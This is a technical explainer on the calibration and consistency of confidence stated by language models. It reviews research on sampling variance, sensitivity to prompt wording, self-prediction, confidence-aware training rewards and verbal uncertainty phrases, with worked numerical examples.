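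Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and mostly too high after the original prompt. This shift also changed which signal was better calibrated in 8 combinations. The average calibration error hardly changed, but only because the opposite errors happened to be about the same size.

Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short answer, whether or not the prompt also asked for confidence. This is probably because the instruction makes longer wordings much less likely. After a bare question, a chatbot may well begin with "The capital of Australia is", which leaves little probability for "Canberra" as the first word.

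Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. For deciding whether to release a model's own answer, they recommend measuring the answer's token probability in the prompt that produced it. Measured this way, token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did, as in Kumaran's tests of models that answer directly. Those tests are also less affected by the choice of prompt because they used lettered options. When Kim and Kang switched to lettered options, changing the prompt moved the AUROC difference by only 0.043 on average and never changed which measure ranked better.

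Two further choices mainly affect calibration: how strictly to mark the answers, and whether to use an option's raw probability or its share of the total probability of the valid options. Requiring an exact match with the answer key lowered accuracy, which brought it closer to the low token probabilities after the bare question and further from the high stated confidence. For Mistral-7B on the film-review test with one of the prompts, Karmakar and Chatterjee got a calibration error of 0.891 using raw probabilities and 0.066 using shares.

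Stated confidence can depend on the wording of the answer being rated. Kim and Kang had models rate answers, including correct ones and plausible wrong ones that other models had written. The models rated the correct answer only 0.056 higher on average, and gave both answers the same rating in 46% of pairs. On TriviaQA, which accepts several forms of many answers, changing from another accepted form to the standard one raised confidence by 0.114. In the less standard form, correct answers got slightly lower ratings than the plausible wrong ones.

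## Why the same question gets different stated probabilities

Even when the question, the answer and the prompt stay the same, a model may put its confidence at 80% in one chat and 90% in the next. The simplest reason is that the rating is itself text, which the program draws at random from the model's token probabilities. Suppose a model is about to write its rating and has these probabilities (invented, with each number counted as one token):

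| Number written | "70" | "80" | "85" | "90" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Over many runs, the ratings average 81.25, with a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Two people who ask the same question will get different numbers nearly three times out of four. Greedy decoding would produce "80" every time. The average of nine independent ratings has a standard error of 6.7/√9, or about 2.2 points.

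The 0.35 is the chance that the model writes "80", not its confidence in the claim. If that chance rose to 0.99, the model would rate the claim more predictably, but its rating would still be about 80%.

The spread also depends on the temperature. In this example, the standard deviation falls to 5.9 points at a temperature of 0.5 and to zero at a temperature of 0, although the model's knowledge of the question is the same at every temperature.

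### Reasoning before the rating

Drawing the number is only the last step at which two runs can differ. If the model reasons first, its rating also depends on which chain of thought it happened to write. The law of total variance separates the two sources (variance is the square of the standard deviation):

Var(rating) = average of Var(rating | reasoning) + Var(average rating | reasoning)

The first term is how much the rating varies after a given chain of thought, averaged over all chains. The second is how much the average rating varies from one chain to another.

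Suppose a model is equally likely to produce either of two chains of reasoning. One leads to ratings with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 3, the other to ratings with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The variance within the chains is (9 + 25)/2 = 17. Each average is 10 points from the overall average of 80, so the variance between the chains is 100. The total variance is 117, which gives a standard deviation of 10.8, and 85% of that variance comes from the difference between the chains.

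Someone who wants to average out the spread therefore has to repeat the reasoning as well as the rating. Here are three ways to collect nine ratings from this model:

| Method | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| Nine chains of thought, one rating each | 3.6 |
| Three chains, three ratings each | 5.9 |
| One chain, nine ratings | 10.1 |

The last method produces ratings that agree closely with one another, but their average will be near either 90 or 70, never near 80. Asking for a second rating in the same chat has the same problem, and the earlier rating is also part of the model's input. Smolin and Wilder's experiment showed that the reasoning also has a large effect in real models.

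### Forking tokens

A single sampled token in the middle of a response can send the reasoning towards a different answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for these *forking tokens* in responses from GPT-3.5. At every position in one response to each question, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the text 30 times from each one, and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per response, so they studied only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

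In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome at the start of the response. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. An estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

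Some forks came in less obvious places, such as a word problem about electricity use where the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket at a certain point. A statistical test detected at least one abrupt shift in 63% of responses to a letter-joining puzzle, 43% on MMLU and 27% on GSM8K, but in no responses to a simple puzzle about coin flips. These percentages are rough because they come from 30 questions per task and one older model.

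Bigelow and colleagues mostly tracked final answers rather than stated confidence, but a fork can also change the stated confidence, because the model then rates a different answer. Suppose a model always rates Canberra at 80% and Sydney at 20%, and names Canberra in six runs out of ten. Its ratings average 56%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. A user who sees only the ratings would think the model is erratic, although its rating of each city never changes. The 56% isn't the model's rating of either city, so anyone averaging ratings across runs should first group them by answer.

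### Different replies at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, but a model on a company's servers may still give different replies to the same prompt. This happens because computers round the numbers they store, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then the 100 would give 101.

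In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines attribute the variation users see mainly to servers processing requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch affects how the computer carries out the calculation, which makes the rounding differences visible, according to a summary of the argument in slides from UNC Charlotte. They reject the common theory that the order of the calculation depends on which of many parallel processors finishes first, because a typical pass through a language model seldom contains the kind of operation that would be affected.

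These differences are normally tiny, so they change a greedy reply only where two tokens are almost tied. In the opening example, "80" leads "85" by 0.35 to 0.25, and rounding wouldn't reverse that. A long chain of thought has many more places for a near-tie, and one changed token can lead to different reasoning from that point on.

Engineers can fix the problem by making the calculation independent of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option that does this in SGLang, a program for running language models. The option slows SGLang by about 34% on average. It also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so users can repeat a run exactly even at temperatures above 0.

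With a fixed seed, the model in the opening example might write "90" every time. This helps when checking someone else's results, but the "90" is still one draw from a distribution with an average of 81.25, and the model could have written other numbers with a different seed.

### Favoured numbers

Models also don't use the whole scale. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight different numbers across the entire dataset, and more than half of its ratings were 95. On average over four datasets, the five most common numbers made up 92% of the ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings clustered in the same way, and both models' ratings still clustered with written reasoning switched on. Changing the scale to 0–9 didn't remove the clustering.

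When a model favours certain numbers, the spread in its ratings between runs can look larger or smaller. If its ratings for a question average 92 but it almost never writes a number between 90 and 95, it has to write 90 on some runs and 95 on others. But if it writes 95 for most questions, its ratings will often match from run to run, whether or not it has assessed the question.

They also leave few possible cut-offs between answers to accept and answers to check. On the film reviews, setting aside the 23.6% of answers with the lowest ratings left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next possible cut-off set aside 39.7% and raised accuracy to 98.7%. Someone who wanted 98% accuracy therefore had to check another 16% of the answers, even though the first cut-off was only 0.1 percentage points short.

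Merdjanovska and colleagues proposed using the probabilities of all the digits instead of just the digits the model wrote:

score = Σ 10d × p(tens digit is d) + Σ d × p(units digit is d)

where d runs from 0 to 9 in both sums. In the opening example, now read one digit at a time, the tens digit is 7 with probability 0.20, 8 with probability 0.60 and 9 with probability 0.20, which contributes 80. The only units digit other than 0 is the 5 in "85", which contributes 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The total is 81.25, the exact average.

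In practice, the method is approximate because an API reports the probabilities of the units digit only for the tens digit that the model wrote. If the model wrote an 8, the chance of a 5 next is 0.25/0.60, and the score is 82.1. If it wrote a 7 or a 9, the units digit is certain to be 0, and the score is 80. The score still varies between runs, but its standard deviation is 1.0 instead of 6.7. The formula would also score "100" as 10, so that reply has to be handled separately.

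The results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets, allow a comparison with simply asking several times:

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated rating | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Average of four stated ratings | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| One rating with weighted digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

The baseline is sorting the texts without asking for confidence. Digit weighting brought some of the benefit of averaging without the extra runs. It also produced at least 630 different scores on each dataset, compared with at most 12 for the plain ratings. These finer scores let a user reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by setting aside 28.1% of the answers.

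However, neither method improved calibration. Both make the rating less random, but they don't correct whatever makes ratings too high or too low on average. Digit weighting also can't average over chains of thought, so in the two-path example it would give a score near 90 after one chain and near 70 after the other.

### Noise or doubt

If a user collects twenty ratings for the same answer, their spread may be random noise around a stable estimate, or it may reflect the model's uncertainty about what the probability is. Averaging the ratings makes sense in both cases, because the middle of a range of plausible values is usually a better estimate than a value picked from it at random. But the size of the spread indicates how unsure the model is only in the second case.

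Zhu and Griffiths describe an early experiment on repeated ratings in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of future events, such as rain on a random day in England in 2025 or Greece leaving the European Union by that year, and of combinations of such events. The models had to reply with only a number between 0 and 1, so they wrote no reasoning first. Each model received every prompt five times at a temperature of 1.

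The ratings varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. People who judge the same event repeatedly show this pattern too. The larger models' ratings varied less and were closer to 0 or 1.

Zhu and Griffiths compare the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement that treats the spread as noise. According to the theory, a person judging the chance of rain has a fixed underlying probability θ in mind but can't read it off directly. Instead, the person mentally draws N cases, finds that x of them are rainy, and moderates the result with a prior expectation of strength β:

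judgement = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

Because x varies by chance, so does the judgement. Its average and variance are

average = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

With β = 1, the formulas give:

| Underlying probability θ | N = 10: average, standard deviation | N = 100: average, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0.13 | 0.50, 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.83, 0.08 | 0.89, 0.03 |
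| 0.99 | 0.91, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.01 |

The spread is largest in the middle of the scale. A larger N reduces it everywhere and lets the averages move towards the ends of the scale, much as larger models did. Even if the theory were right about a model, averaging the model's ratings wouldn't recover θ, because the prior shifts every judgement in the same direction. With N = 10 and θ = 0.90, the average settles at 0.83.

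A rival theory replaces the prior with random errors in the mental samples. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data fit both theories, and they favour the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds. The pattern is weak evidence for either theory, because a scale bounded at both ends tends to produce it anyway. Ratings that average 0.98 can't go far above that or often fall far below it without lowering the average. Ratings between 0 and 1 with an average of m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), which is highest at m = 0.5.

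Their theoretical argument can also support the other reading. They treat a language model as if it considered a range of values for the event's probability, weighted each by how well it fitted the prompt, and wrote one of them down. To connect this with the Bayesian Sampler, they look only at the most probable reply. But they measured the spread at a temperature of 1, where the same equation implies that the model draws its reply from the whole weighted range instead of always giving the most probable one. A wide spread would then reflect uncertainty about the probability rather than noise around a single estimate.

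The spread in a base model's stated probabilities may also only reproduce disagreement among the writers it learned from. Some may have put the chance of an event at 70% and others at 90%, which may or may not mean that the evidence is thin.

Separating noise from doubt requires comparing questions with the same average rating. A model might give an average of 50% both for a fair coin and for an election in a country it knows little about. There is reason to doubt the 50% itself only for the election, so if spread measures doubt, it should be wider there. More generally, among questions with the same average, the spread should help to predict how far that average is from the truth. Zhu and Griffiths couldn't check this when they published in January 2024, because the events they asked about were still in the future.

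Without such a test, a wide spread is a good reason not to rely on any one of the numbers, under either interpretation. A narrow spread is much less informative, because a model that habitually writes "50" will show no spread for the coin or the election.

### Changing the words of the prompt

Two users rarely type exactly the same prompt. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much differences in wording affect ten kinds of confidence score, including stated confidence, in 11 models. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They used greedy decoding, so random sampling couldn't add to the variation, and compared scores only where the answers had the same meaning.

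Stated confidence varied little across the ten wordings, with a standard deviation that averaged about 0.01 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.02 on PopQA.

The ratings also changed little when the meaning of the answer changed. In a second test, Xia and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They then measured how much more the scores differed between groups than within them. For stated confidence, this extra difference averaged 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. For P(True), it averaged 0.18 and 0.25.

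One explanation is that a model's rating mostly reflects the question, perhaps how familiar or difficult it looks, and only slightly the answer. A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows that standard measures can easily miss this. Their score equaled the chance of answering each question correctly, regardless of the answer given. It had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though right and wrong answers to the same question always got the same score.

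These models stated nearly the same confidence whatever the wording, but it was usually far from their accuracy, with an average calibration error of 0.61 on PopQA.

The ten wordings differed only mildly, and larger changes to the prompt can have larger effects. Gemma's two sets of ratings for the same answers correlated at only 0.63 when the request for a rating came at a different point, and Pawitan and Holmes got very different measures of GPT-4o's confidence from scores and from betting odds. A user can probably ignore small differences in phrasing, but two different ways of asking for confidence may not give similar results.

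### How much current models vary

More recent models can be quite steady, even on questions about the future. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) developed AuditForecast, a procedure in which a model searches the web, calculates a base probability (using a statistical model where one fits), and then adjusts the odds for each relevant piece of news that the base probability leaves out. They ran the procedure five times on each of 50 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The standard deviation of the final probability averaged 0.041 for GPT-5.4 and 0.039 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. It was below 0.10 for at least 94% of the questions.

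Every run included new searches and new reasoning, so these figures include variation from those steps as well as from sampling the final number. The structured procedure may have reduced the variation, since it directs the model to calculate where a simpler prompt would let it guess. Forecasts close to 0 or 1 would also lower the average variation, because they have little room to vary.

A model's stated probability can change much more when the procedure changes than when the same procedure is run again. One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026 (they closed below). With AuditForecast, GPT-5.4 started from a base probability of 0.236, or odds of 0.308. It multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak overnight markets, by 0.78 for Apple's recent failures to stay above $300, and by 1.12 for the company's good results, which gave a probability of 0.19. With an open-source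 research procedure, the same model gave 0.43. Two of OpenAI's research systems gave 0.45 and 0.75.

Cao and colleagues used this example to illustrate the advantages of their procedure, so the differences may be larger than usual. Even so, GPT-5.4's two forecasts differ by about six times its typical standard deviation between runs. Five runs of either procedure would have given a narrow range of numbers that did not include the other forecast.

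Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, collected a much larger set of repeated ratings, though of optimism rather than probability. They told GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a particular date and to rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They ran each of 6,075 prompts three times. The standard deviation of the ratings for a single prompt averaged 2.2 points, and differences between prompts accounted for about 96% of the total variance.

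That percentage depends on how much the prompts vary as well as how consistently the model answers. The ratings covered different companies and more than twenty years of good and bad economic news, so they would be expected to differ widely. The same 2.2 points would be a much larger share of the variance in a set of confidence ratings that nearly all fall between 85 and 95. Many prompts also listed the executive's earlier answers and the model's earlier predictions, which probably kept the new ratings close to the old ones.

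Graham and colleagues made all their runs around the same time. They warn that repeating them later would probably give different numbers, because a company can change the model behind a name such as "gpt-5.4" without notice. A user who gets 80% in March and 65% in June may be seeing the effect of such a change, which repeating the question in March would not have revealed.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

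Suppose the answers that the model in the opening example rates this way are right 60% of the time. Its average rating of 81.25 is then 21.25 points too high. The typical (root-mean-square) error of an average of n independent ratings combines this fixed error, the bias, with the random one:

error = √(bias² + variance / n)

For this model and for one that has the same spread but no bias, the typical errors are:

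| Number of ratings averaged | Biased model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 21.4 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 21.25 | 0 |

Averaging nine ratings removes two thirds of the unbiased model's error but little of the biased model's. Without an answer key, a user can't tell from the ratings which of the two models they have.

The forecasting results suggest that noise is also the smaller problem in practice. The Brier score of a single run is, on average, the score of the averaged forecast plus the variance between runs. A standard deviation of about 0.04 adds roughly 0.002. On the full set of Polymarket questions, GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast had a Brier score of 0.1225, so averaging many runs would probably have lowered it by only a percent or two. The rest of the score comes from events that nobody could have predicted with certainty and from errors that recur in every run.

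Consistent ratings can still be inaccurate. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.4's CFO ratings had a reliability of 0.985, meaning that only 1.5% of their variance was due to chance. Yet they accounted for only about 27% of the variance in the real executives' answers. Removing the remaining chance variation would raise that figure by less than half a percentage point.

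## What a user can meaningfully ask a model to report

Averaging repeated ratings makes the number more stable but doesn't show what it measures. The question "How sure are you?" doesn't specify which probability the model should give. More specific requests have true answers that someone can check.

The table below gives five such requests, with true replies for the invented model that names Canberra with probability 0.60 and Sydney with probability 0.40. As in the opening section, suppose that leading answers with a concept probability of 0.60 are right 75% of the time, and that this run produced "Canberra".

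| Request | True reply | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is this answer to be right? | 75% | Compare many such replies with an answer key |
| How often would you give this answer if I asked again? | 60% | Ask again in new chats and count |
| What else might you have answered, and how often? | Sydney, 40% | Count the other answers in the same chats |
| How likely is rain in Canberra tomorrow? | 30%, if it rains on 30% of such days | Compare many forecasts with what happened |
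| Would you answer if a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 2? | Yes | Vary the cost and add up the points |

### Being right and repeating the answer

The 75% and the 60% are both true of the same answer because the 75% describes how often answers of this kind match the facts, while the 60% describes what the model writes. They would be equal only if the model's concept probabilities were calibrated.

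If the run had produced "Sydney" instead, the true repeat rate would be 40%, and the chance of being right would be at most 25%, because leading answers like "Canberra" are right 75% of the time and all other answers share what remains.

Checking whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right requires an answer key and many questions. Comparing its answers to the same question in separate chats is a partial check that requires neither. If a model gives Canberra a 75% chance of being Australia's capital in one chat and Sydney a 70% chance in another, at least one figure is too high, because only one city can be the capital and the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

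Anyone can check how often a model repeats an answer by asking the same question repeatedly, but the rate depends on the sampling temperature. The prompt doesn't normally include the temperature, so even a model that could predict its own answers would have to guess the temperature to estimate this rate.

### Can a model predict its own reruns?

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) tested how well one response predicts what a model will answer when given the same prompt again. They used two small open-weight reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B, and ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.6. The prompts contained logic puzzles, claims to check against Wikipedia and, for OLMo only, maths word problems. For each response, they measured prediction against the share of the other runs that reached the same final answer.

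The researchers trained a forecaster for each model. It starts as a copy of the model, with an added output that reads the prompt, the reasoning and the answer and predicts the repeat rate. They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text without special training. The measure was Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the responses in the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to it. For Qwen3.5-2B, the results were:

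| Predictor | Correlation with the repeat rate |
|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 |
| Log-likelihood of the final answer | 0.206 |

OLMo also read its own responses and predicted its own repeat rate, which is close to what a user would be asking for. It did substantially worse than its trained forecaster, and worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. OLMo has only 7 billion parameters and may be bad at forecasting in general, so larger models might predict themselves better. But this result is no evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting its own answers.

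OLMo's hidden states contained at least some of the information needed for a better prediction. When Levy and colleagues left OLMo's network unchanged and trained only a new output on its hidden states, the correlation was 0.475, compared with 0.568 for the full forecaster. However, a network of the same design that started from random weights reached 0.477. This means much of the signal is available from the text of the response, without access to OLMo's internals. Without the reasoning, the full forecaster's correlation fell to 0.316.

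The forecasters also need training on similar questions. On a dataset left out of training, their correlations ranged from 0.005 to 0.242. For someone with one question, asking it several more times is simpler and more reliable.

### Listing the other answers

A model could also describe the spread of its answers in a sentence, such as "probably Canberra, but possibly Sydney". *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score called SelfReflect for judging such summaries. It is based on the idea that a perfect summary would be as useful for predicting the model's next answer as a large sample of its previous answers.

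To compute the score, the researchers sample 50 answers to a question, then draw 50 fresh ones and hide one word at a time in each. A second model, the judge, predicts each hidden word twice, once with the summary in its prompt and once with the first 50 answers instead. The score is the average distance between the judge's two sets of probabilities, so lower is better.

Suppose the first 50 answers name Canberra 30 times and Sydney 20 times, and the fresh answer is "The capital is", followed by the hidden word. A judge that sees the 50 answers should give Canberra 0.60 and Sydney 0.40. With invented figures for what it predicts from three summaries, the distances would be:

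| Summary | Canberra / Sydney | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "Canberra or Sydney" | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "Canberra (60%) or Sydney (40%)" | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0 |

The distance here is the amount of probability that would have to move from one city to the other.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the score on summaries whose quality they already knew. It ranked a good summary above one with altered facts 99.8% of the time, and above an accurate but incomplete one 94.2% of the time. A language model that graded the summaries directly got the second, harder comparison right only 47.9% of the time. The score was less reliable about proportions, ranking a summary with percentages above a bare list of the same answers 83% of the time.

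The researchers then tested 16 assistant models on 3,000 factual questions. Each model produced its greedy answer, a summary of all the possible answers, and a summary written after reasoning about the possibilities. It also summarised ten or twenty of its own sampled answers. The scores for three of the larger models, in thousandths, were:

| Model | Greedy answer | Summary | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of ten samples |
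|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

When these models were asked to describe their possible answers, the descriptions gave a less faithful picture of those answers than a single answer with no mention of alternatives. Giving the models ten of their own sampled answers improved the scores of all but the two smallest of the 16 models. Four models trained to reason showed the same pattern.

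A single answer is hard to beat as a summary because it is ideal whenever the model always gives that answer, as Gemma 3 27B did on 71% of the questions. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned first, it often listed alternatives it would hardly ever have given. On 36% of the questions, its summary offered several answers even though its samples all agreed. It seems to have listed answers someone might give rather than those it would give itself.

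The scores have no natural scale, so it is hard to tell how much a drop from 91 to 85 matters to a reader. But on one set of questions, human-written summaries of Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90, compared with 88 for the model's own summaries. Models can evidently describe a set of answers well when it is included in their input.

Summaries of samples also contained the correct answer more often than greedy answers did (76.0% versus 71.3% on one dataset). But a reply that names several answers is more likely to include the right one, so this is weak evidence that the summaries are more useful.

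To apply the method by hand, a user can ask the question in ten new chats and paste the answers into another one. For short answers, counting how often each one appears works just as well.

### The probability of an event

A model's reported probability for an event is accurate if it matches how often such events happen, given the available evidence. Users can get this probability by asking for it directly, because the probability that a model writes the word "rain" is different from the probability that it will rain. They also need to ask about an outcome that will be clear later, such as whether Apple's shares will close above $300 on 19 May, rather than whether Apple will "do well this spring".

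One outcome is almost no evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good, so checking requires many forecasts. GPT-5.4's Brier score on the Polymarket questions was 0.1225, about half the 0.25 a model would get by always answering "50%", but that standard is easy to beat when many questions have an obvious favourite. Its forecasts also changed with the procedure, so a user has reason to ask how the model arrived at its number.

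### Whether to answer when mistakes are costly

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero when p(1 + c) is greater than c, so the model should answer when

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, the threshold is 0.50. It rises to 0.67 for a penalty of 2 points, 0.80 for 4 and 0.90 for 9. With a 75% chance of being right, the Australia model should answer when the penalty is 2 points but not when it is 4.

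Using the repeat rate instead would lead to a worse decision. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, a model that relied on its 60% repeat rate would abstain and earn nothing, while answering would earn 0.75 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 points on average.

A user can also infer a model's confidence from whether it answers or abstains under different penalties for a wrong answer. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point and abstaining 0. If the model answers when the penalty is 2 points but abstains when it is 4, it is acting as if its chance of being right were between 0.67 and 0.80. Testing the same penalties on questions with known answers would show whether that range is accurate.

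The evidence on such decisions is mixed. The most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment mostly chose in line with their stated probabilities, but weaker ones were less consistent. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, which stated no penalty for mistakes, GPT-4o withheld so many right answers that its caution would improve its average score only if each mistake lost more than about 1.5 points. Stated confidence seems to follow a model's readiness to commit to an answer more closely than its accuracy, so asking whether it would commit under a stated penalty at least asks for what it may already be reporting.

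Training often discourages abstaining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the standard way of training reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With no penalty for mistakes, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and a guess is never worse than "I don't know".

### Why a Brier score rewards the true probability

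Developers can instead train a model on the quality of its confidence reports. The difficulty is that nobody knows the true chance that a given answer is right, only whether it was right. The Brier score gets around this. If the true chance is p and the model reports q, its average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. Training on right and wrong answers therefore pushes the report towards the true chance, although that chance never appears in the data. Not every reasonable-looking penalty does this. For an answer with a 75% chance of being right, the average penalties would be:

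| Reported confidence | Brier score (squared gap) | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.210 | 0.450 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), a model minimizes its expected penalty by claiming certainty in any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

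### Scoring the confidence tokens

Because a language model draws its rating from many possible numbers, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score by averaging the penalty over all the numbers the model might write:

penalty = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i, from 0 to 100, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The average penalty is provably smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance that the answer is right.

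In the previous section's example, the model's ratings had an average of 81.25 and a standard deviation of 6.7 points, for answers that were right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.290, of which 0.240 is unavoidable, 0.045 comes from the ratings being too high and 0.004 from their spread. Training on this penalty would mostly lower the ratings, but it would also make the model write the same number each time.

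The researchers trained three small assistant models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, the results were:

| Model | Calibration error, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 / 0.108 | 0.592 / 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 / 0.287 | 0.616 / 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 / 0.188 | 0.522 / 0.681 |

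The improvement is uneven. Qwen's ratings remained far too high, and its calibration error on school-level maths hardly changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach the ideal the proof describes, depending on the data and the model.

The Llama model was also trained to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had a calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. A much smaller model can therefore give better-calibrated ratings after training, which is further reason to doubt that models have special insight into their own reliability.

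### Rewarding answers and confidence together

ConfTuner trains the rating of an answer that the model has already given. Damani and colleagues trained both at once through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and receives a reward for each. Their reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

Under a Brier penalty alone, a model could lose nothing by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0%. Adding y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, prevents this. The average reward is then p² − (q − p)², where p is the answer's true chance of being right and q is the reported chance. This is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and reports its true chance. In the Australia example, answering Canberra and reporting 75% gets an average reward of 0.56, while answering Sydney gets at most 0.06.

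The logarithmic score, which penalizes a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q), also rewards reporting the true probability when used alone. But its penalties have no upper limit and can outweigh the point for being right. If the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would score higher on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0%.

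The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on HotpotQA questions with supporting passages. They removed some or all of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets:

| Reward in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA / others | Calibration error, HotpotQA / others | AUROC, HotpotQA / others |
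|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and it improved calibration more than prompting did. Instructing the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a rating lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when it was instructed to skip that analysis.

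An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. On such questions, the model's ratings for rival answers also added up to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than for the ordinarily trained model. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward in a later method that has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer.

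Neither ConfTuner nor the calibration reward trains a model to report its repeat rate. Someone who wants that figure should still count.

### Words or numbers

Many people would rather read "very likely" than "85%", but a phrase can be checked only if the reader and the model attach similar probabilities to it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the values that people gave to 115 expressions of uncertainty in earlier psychological studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted models to use such phrases in their answers and calculated which value for each phrase would best predict whether the answer was right. For GPT-4o on SciQ, some of the values were:

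| Phrase | People | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

Read literally, this means that GPT-4o was right about a third of the time when it wrote "very likely" and never when it wrote "likely", which is hard to believe. The fitting used only 300 questions per dataset, so some phrases may have been rare, and the method pushes phrases with similar spelling toward similar values. The scale may also be relative, since the values at its two ends are exactly 0 and 1. It is safer to conclude that answers marked "very likely" were less reliable than those marked "I think", which is the reverse of what a reader would assume.

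Phrases can still help rank answers. With the fitted values, GPT-4o's phrases reached an AUROC of 0.700 on SciQ and 0.573 on TriviaQA. With the human values, they did worse than chance on GSM8K, at 0.41. Duan and colleagues found that values fitted to one model worked moderately well for others, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on SciQ.

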